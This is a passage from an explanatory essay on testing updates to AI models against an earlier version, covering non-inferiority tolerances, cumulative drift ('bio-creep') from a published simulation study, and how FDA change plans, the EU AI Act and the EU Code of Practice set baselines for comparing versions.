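The repair would pass with a tolerance of 0.1 points. Such a tolerance is reasonable when the incumbent has a known fault, provided the developer sets it before seeing the results.

The calculation covers only medication. If the repair also had a 5% chance of an unnoticed side effect as bad as 4,000 dangerous answers a month, the expected harm would cancel the expected benefit. The developer can reduce that risk by sending only conversations about medication to the repaired model and the rest to the incumbent.

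An incumbent can also become less safe without any update, as people find new ways around its safeguards and its medical knowledge goes out of date. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* describes the same difficulty, the "update problem", for medical regulators dealing with software that keeps learning. If regulators approve software that can change, they may expose patients to risks that develop later, but if they approve only locked versions, they strongly limit the benefits.

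### Errors and losses that add up

Suppose the developer tests 20 updates, and each test has a 5% chance of passing an update that breaks the tolerance. If all 20 updates break the tolerance and the tests are independent, the chance of releasing at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only five of the 20 break it, the chance is about 23%.

Losses can also add up when every test gives the right answer. If the tolerance is half a point and each accepted model becomes the next baseline, 20 accepted updates can lose 10 points even though none of them exceeds the tolerance.

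More precise testing makes this drift more likely. With a standard error of 0.3 points, a candidate with a true loss of 0.25 points passes a non-inferiority test with a half-point tolerance 21% of the time. If the developer collects nine times as much data to cut the standard error to 0.1, the same candidate passes 80% of the time. The more precise test is working correctly, since the loss is within the tolerance, but 20 such updates would add up to a five-point loss.

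Accuracy drifts downwards over a chain of updates only if something consistently makes the candidates less accurate. If the true changes in accuracy were scattered evenly around zero, gains and losses would tend to cancel, and the tests would reject more of the losses than the gains. Downward drift is a greater risk when the developer trains every update for something else, such as shorter or cheaper answers, and uses accuracy only as a check.

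### The bio-creep study

Researchers who run drug trials call this drift bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one that passed, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep for diagnostic software that a manufacturer keeps updating.

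They scored each model on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points on either measure and improved at least one. In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Every update was acceptable, but each consecutive pair lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

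When the manufacturer tested each proposed update against the current model, about nine updates passed over 200 time points. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% for the original model to 71.5%, and specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9%. When the manufacturer tested against the original model instead, both measures ended at about 78%.

Feng and colleagues also tried an error budget policy, which requires each proposal to be acceptable relative to every model approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time points to 0.2. Each proposal's tests use up part of the budget, which the manufacturer gets back once those tests are outside the window. With an unlimited window, the budget would run down and the manufacturer could approve almost nothing. The 15-point window avoids this, but the limit still permits about 2.5 bad approvals over 200 time points.

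The table gives the average sensitivity, in per cent, over each whole simulation. In the second simulation, proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternately declined and improved. In the third, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing dataset. In the fourth, every proposal was 4 points better than the current model.

| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then swings | Growing data | Large improvements |
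|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Accept every update | not reported | 76.2 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Test against the current model | 76.1 | 79.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Test against the original model | 78.1 | 76.6 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| Error budget | 78.4 | 78.7 | 82.5 | 75.3 |

Never updating was the best policy only when nearly every proposed update was harmful, and on growing data it was almost 35 points worse than accepting every proposal. This is the study's clearest evidence against assuming that refusing updates is safe.

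Testing against the original model prevented the steady decline but handled the swings badly. Once the software had improved, proposals much worse than the current version still looked acceptable next to the weak original, and about 42 updates passed. The error budget performed nearly as well as the best policy in the first two simulations, which Feng and colleagues had designed to provoke bad approvals, but it was slower to adopt good updates in the other two. Its protection against bad updates is worth the delay if a manufacturer's proposals might be poor.

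The error budget's protection depends on stable conditions. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the models change over time, updating under the error budget gave an average sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. The follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such procedures control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. People's use of a language model changes from month to month, so a developer can't assume that this condition holds.

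### Three remedies for drift

For a language model, the simplest remedy is to require each candidate to pass two tests, one against the original model and one against the best version so far, each at the full 5% error level. With a half-point tolerance, the product could then fall more than half a point below its best version only through a test error. The developer has to keep the old models usable and run them on current prompts.

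The developer can lower the 64% risk with an error budget. Testing each update at the 0.25% level keeps the chance of any bad release over 20 updates below 5%. By the normal approximation used earlier, this takes only about 2.2 times as many test prompts for the same power.

Dividing the tolerance in the same way is impractical because it requires too many prompts. Limiting the total loss over 20 updates to half a point would leave each update a tolerance of 0.025 points. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would then need 20² = 400 times as many prompts, or about 10 million instead of 25,000 with the paired questions in the earlier example. Sharing the error level across updates and keeping the baseline fixed requires far fewer prompts.

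Neither remedy reveals a loss that the score doesn't measure. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. A developer who releases five updates a year, moves the baseline each time and tolerates a half-point loss per update could lose up to 2.5 points between annual reviews. A review can include new tests and long conversations that nobody had thought of when the first model came out, but customers may have built products on the declining model before the experts review it.

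### Regulators and earlier versions

Regulators also compare new versions with old ones. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a non-binding FDA guidance whose current version was issued in August 2025, explains how makers of AI-enabled devices can avoid repeated submissions. The manufacturer submits a plan listing the intended changes, the methods and acceptance criteria for testing them, and their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. A change that misses its criteria falls outside the plan and will probably need a new submission.

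The law behind these plans limits drift. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version that FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. An updated version can become the baseline only after FDA clears it in a later submission. Performance could still decline slowly across successive clearances, but not through unreviewed updates alone. The guidance's definition of a testing protocol includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance but attaches no probability to them.

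Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must normally repeat the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after release, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. This resembles the declared change envelopes of Usama and Qadir, though the Act doesn't require measurement of changes outside the declaration. The Act sets no error level and doesn't require the new version to be as good as the old one, but the system must still meet the Act's requirements.

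These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

For the most advanced general-purpose models, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a more explicit comparison. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission notes that its safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular large-scale risk, such as help with biological weapons, if it meets three conditions relative to a safe reference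 model:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, apart from minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, and has no other reason, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

The benchmarks measure capabilities that could be dangerous, so a higher score is worse. A model that meets the conditions for a risk doesn't need independent external evaluation for it. If it meets them for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report to the EU's AI Office. The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover uncertainty, but sets no error level or numerical tolerance. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the clause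 as "pretty broad ranging". The speaker imagines a developer who trains three models at once, demonstrates that one is safe and applies similar mitigations to another.

Under the Code, a model can normally serve as a reference only if the developer has completed a full risk assessment of it and found the risks acceptable, so a chain of light comparisons can't keep moving the baseline. However, a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without that assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exception rests on the assumption that the status quo is safe. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped.

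| | Baseline | What the developer must show | Error level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | The version cleared or approved before changes under the plan | The change is in the plan and meets its criteria | Depends on each plan's criteria |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | The first conformity assessment | The documentation described the change in advance | None |
| EU Code of Practice | A safe reference model | No material increase in the risk | None |

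### The record of the incumbent

The best argument for using the incumbent as a baseline is that real use has tested it far more thoroughly than any evaluation can. Suppose the incumbent has answered 10 million requests with no reports of a particular serious failure, and that people would have reported it. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10 million. A candidate that passes 10,000 test requests without that failure has an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, a thousand times higher. Real use also covers failures that nobody thought to test for, which a calculation like the medication example leaves out.

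A relative limit is also easier to agree on, because people who disagree about how much bad medical advice is tolerable can still agree that an update shouldn't add to it. A relative limit also works when a score of zero from the grader has no particular meaning.

The argument from experience is weak for harms that people don't notice or have no reason to report. It also doesn't support an incumbent with a known fault, because in that case the record is evidence against the incumbent.

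### Harms that need an absolute limit

Some harms are unacceptable even at the incumbent's rate. If the incumbent gives usable instructions for a weapon in 5% of skilled attempts, a developer who uses only a relative limit can release a candidate that does so in 4.9%. A relative limit also does not account for growth in use. If the number of users rises tenfold and the failure rate stays the same, ten times as many failures will occur without any regression.

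An absolute limit, like HC-RLHF's fixed threshold, applies however bad the incumbent is. The main part of the Code uses roughly this kind of limit: developers must define in advance which risks are acceptable, add a safety margin, and proceed only if the model's risks are within the limit. Further training that materially changes a model's capabilities or tendencies requires a new full assessment before release. But the Code allows qualitative estimates such as "moderate" or "critical", so whether a model meets the limit may be a matter of judgement. Judgement is almost unavoidable for the rarest harms, because confirming a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million test responses without a failure.

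If the incumbent breaks an absolute limit, keeping it is no longer a safe fallback. Under the Code, developers in this position are to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. In the weapons example, the developer could block the topic with a filter while working on a better repair.

For severe harms, a developer needs both an absolute and a relative limit, because an absolute limit alone would let a very safe model decline until it reached that limit. A relative limit is usually enough for ordinary quality, where few people could say what score is acceptable.

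### Keeping every version for comparison

A developer could check how well its baseline works by keeping the original model and every accepted version, and having people compare them once a year on new prompts. If the original beats the current version on any important slice, the tests have allowed drift and the developer should fix the baseline.

For each known flaw, the developer would also record when it found the flaw, when it released a repair, and how much harm users suffered in between. It would compare the total harm from waiting with the harm from repairs that went wrong. If waiting did more harm, repairs should get a wider tolerance than other updates. These records can't determine where to set an absolute limit. People outside the company, including those who would suffer the harm, should have a say in how much is acceptable.
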